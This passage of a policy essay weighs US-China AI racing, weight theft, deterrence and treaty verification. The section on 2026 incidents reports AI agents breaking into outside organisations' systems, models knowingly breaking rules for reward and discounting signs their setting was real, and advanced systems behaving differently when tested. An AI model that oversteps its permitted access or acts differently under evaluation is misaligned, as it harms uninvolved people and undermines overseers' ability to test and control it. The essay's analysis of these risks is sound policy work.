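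That is decent evidence against the view that Chinese companies can only copy, but it doesn't show that copying is unimportant. As Maier explains, K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3. It differs mainly in its later training, so anything K3 gained from American outputs could have carried over.

Theft of model weights would be worse. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and notes that the labs aren't on track to secure themselves against a state. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies China could run, but China could still study the stolen model and build on it.

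Suppose a security requirement delays American companies by two weeks, and a theft would wipe out a 93-day lead. The requirement then saves more of the lead, on average, than the delay uses up if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. That seems a modest improvement to ask of a weakly defended company facing a determined state. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety rules that don't prevent theft, such as incident reporting.

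In November 2026, Washington and the American labs acted against chip smuggling, the rental of chips just outside China, and distillation. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks these moves have lengthened the US lead from between three and six months to nine. If he is roughly right, stopping leaks adds several times as much to the lead as light safety duties would take away. His estimate is early, though, and Raschka's measure of the lead was still 93 days a few days later.

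### Does giving up rules buy security?

Abiri argues most directly against the idea that a country can win first and regulate afterwards. He says this works only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer despite the dangers of arriving carelessly, and he rejects all three claims. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The rival therefore soon has the same dangerous capabilities, and if both countries drop their safeguards, both end up less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

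The first step is weaker than it looks. Test scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so the gap in scores can shrink even if the gap in time doesn't. Epoch AI found open models about three months behind in October 2025 and about four months behind, on average, from January 2026. Chinese companies quickly match each American model, but by then American companies have released a newer one. The lead is short but has lasted, and a month's delay may shorten it by a month for as long as the race goes on. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive once AI improves itself, that month could matter a great deal.

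The best reply to Abiri is that if capabilities spread within months, as his evidence suggests, American rules can't keep dangerous ones out of the world for long either. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, and no American law on testing would have stopped Z.ai from releasing it.

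This reply is strong for misuse by hackers or terrorists, where American rules alone would mainly give defenders a few months to prepare. It is weaker for loss of control, because the first system capable of escaping human control will probably come from whichever country is ahead, which for now is the United States. A rule that binds American developers would therefore apply where the danger is likely to appear first, even if Chinese companies reached the same point a few months later.

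## Is the danger shared, and can rivals act on it?

Bengio's reply depends on both governments fearing loss of control over AI. Governments act on dangers they believe in, and people still disagree about how likely this one is.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations into these break-ins as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward, knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

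Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

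The incidents support one step in Bengio's argument, that a capable system with a difficult goal will tend to find ways around its limits. They also harmed people who had no part in building the systems. But these agents were far from superintelligent, and their developers could still switch them off and study what had gone wrong. The incidents make loss of control more plausible but don't show how likely it is.

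Expert opinion doesn't settle that either. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The analysts ABC interviewed agreed that such a disaster would devastate both countries but disagreed about how likely it was. Better testing may not resolve the disagreement soon, because the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

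### How the danger looks from China

Chinese leaders say they take the danger seriously. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen two months later and asked for more coordination against safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

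Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner like Bengio, signed a statement with him and others at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories called for several red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Chinese companies have varied in their caution. Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability before release, while Z.ai released a model that can turn security fixes into attacks.

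Many in China also suspect American motives. The *Global Times* accuses the United States of "fearmongering over China" in the headline of its article on Amodei's proposed slowdown. The charge is about American warnings about China rather than AI, but the two often come together. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and Washington restricts China's access to chips. A Chinese official could believe that ASI is dangerous and still suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

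Americans have a similar reason to doubt Xi. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, so it loses little by calling for caution. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which would suit a country short of advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to ASI. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that they are judging China's public behaviour. A government with a secret programme would behave the same way in public, and a shortage of chips can look like restraint. Still, those who say China is racing should have to show it, since they use the claim to justify risking everyone's safety.

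### Why shared danger may not stop a race

Two governments that both believed in the danger might still race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), one of the works Rendall and colleagues draw on. Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the chance that this AI is safe.

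If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than *d* below the leader's, so its expected payoff is at most just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety no higher than *d*/*e* to stay in front. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

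| Size of the lead (*d*) | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Both teams know that a disaster would ruin them, and they run a large risk of one anyway. This is a serious problem for Bengio's hope that a common danger will bring rivals together. An official who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter if China won has an enmity close to 1. The model also partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a longer lead lets the leader be more careful.

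Information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two completely hostile teams have capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk rises to about 67%, because closely matched teams see how close they are and cut safety in response. Telling a rival how capable your AI is could therefore do harm. But showing a rival that you are keeping to a safety standard could support an agreement, which the model doesn't allow for.

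The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that each added bit of safety slows development by the same amount. In practice, some precautions barely slow development, and Chinese companies learn from American ones, so they also slow down when American companies do. The model also leaves out government. A law that binds every American developer could stop American companies from racing each other to cut corners, though the race with China would remain.

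### Three dangers, and the case for racing anyway

The first danger in Rendall and colleagues' paper is that the United States might lose the race it started. The second is war, and the third is loss of control.

Racing could make war more likely in several ways. Armies would hand more decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power and expect to win. If a government feared that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines, it might be quick to fire, even if the fear was mistaken. Taiwan, which China claims, also makes much of the world's advanced chips.

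Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a country would attack to stop a rival's AI project. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war over work that looks harmless, especially against a nuclear-armed opponent, but the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also note that leaders who dismiss ASI as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

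People who want to race can reasonably reply that American restraint removes these dangers only if China holds back too. If China kept racing alone, the United States would be more likely to lose, and the risks of war and loss of control would remain. Rendall and colleagues warn that American racing could provoke China into racing, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how likely American restraint is to prevent it. Aschenbrenner would add that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength.

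Rendall and colleagues raise three objections to his plan. An American monopoly on ASI could empower a dictator at home. China might attack before the United States achieved that monopoly. And the US government would have to care enough about safety to slow down once it was ahead, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether ASI would do what people intend. The last objection is the most damaging because the plan relies on that slowdown. Legal duties to test, and to stop when tests go badly, would make a slowdown more likely, so even his case for racing gives some support to safety rules.

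A country can help a rival control AI without any agreement between them. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing ways of keeping AI under control too. This goes a step beyond the joint research that Bengio proposed, which would need both countries to take part.

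### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI to sabotage the rival's project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and possibly going as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage should keep both sides from rushing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and manufacturing more chips in the United States.

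Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require trust or even a shared fear of losing control. Each side only has to fear the other's supremacy, and both do. Deterrence also weakens the argument for racing, because going faster won't secure a decisive advantage for the US when China would attack to prevent it.

But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Dangerous progress in AI is harder to recognise, and an intelligence explosion might happen inside a company's existing data centres. A government could act too late if it waited for proof, or start a needless war if it acted on suspicion. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's project, which leaves bombing targets inside a nuclear power. Deterrence might still discourage an open rush to ASI, but it would do much less to prevent an accident in a project that nobody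 thought was dangerous, so it is a poor substitute for safety rules.

### What a treaty would need

Bengio says a successful treaty requires the parties to have a common interest, in this case avoiding human extinction, and a way to verify each other's compliance. The common interest depends on governments understanding the risk. He thinks verification is especially hard for AI because software is easy to change and hide.

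His most promising suggestion is to build the controls into hardware. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could require chips that can't be hidden and that run only code approved by an authority both sides have chosen. Inspectors would then need to track chips rather than search for programs.

Bengio acknowledges two weaknesses in chip controls. Someone could discover a much cheaper way to train AI, so that a dangerous project would no longer need many controlled chips. The controls also do little to stop someone who has stolen a finished model's weights. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to let people build ASI on widely available hardware in the long run, so the controls may work only temporarily.

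There is also a political problem, because China would have to accept chips that can block its code, and if the chips were American it would reasonably suspect a hidden off switch. China is also buying fewer American chips. Bessent said in November that it had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, but the more successful China becomes at making them, the less a control built into American chips can verify. Export restrictions help preserve the American lead now, but they may make a future treaty harder to check by giving China another reason to do without American chips.

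A simpler treaty could start with large data centres, which are hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI have already used satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest. Such images can't show what the chips are doing, so they could help enforce a limit on data centre size but not a duty to test models or report accidents. To enforce those duties, the two countries would need inspectors or trustworthy records from the chips themselves.

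### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which use nearly the same wording. The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

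If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation through the incident channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

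Trump kept to that line when he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, Trump's administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries.

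Accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on basic safety measures. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement, only Xi's appeal for human control.

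| Subject | What the two sides would do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether talks lead to any limits |
| Incident channel | Communicate about AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must disclose |
| Military decisions, as described by Bessent | Keep people involved in major operations | How it would work, and how either side could check |
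| "Minimum guardrails", as reported by BigGo Finance | Set basic safety measures | What the measures are, and whether China describes the deal the same way |

None of this limits what either country may build, and there are no inspections or penalties. The military promise would reduce the danger of machines starting a war if both sides keep it, though a person who approves whatever the machine recommends is still technically involved in the decision. The promise wouldn't prevent a laboratory from losing control of an ASI.

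The talks give Bengio some encouragement on his first condition. Both leaders now treat AI as a subject they can gain from discussing, and Xi has repeatedly named human control as a common aim. Trump's record is much weaker, since he accepted a channel for accidents while resisting rules that might prevent them. The two governments have announced nothing on verification. So far, the talks mainly show that rivals can discuss the danger while continuing to race. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

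Smaller steps may be easier. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one, and they could practice using the channel before they need it. Neither would have to give up any of its lead. If they can't even agree on when to warn each other, a treaty limiting ASI is a long way off.
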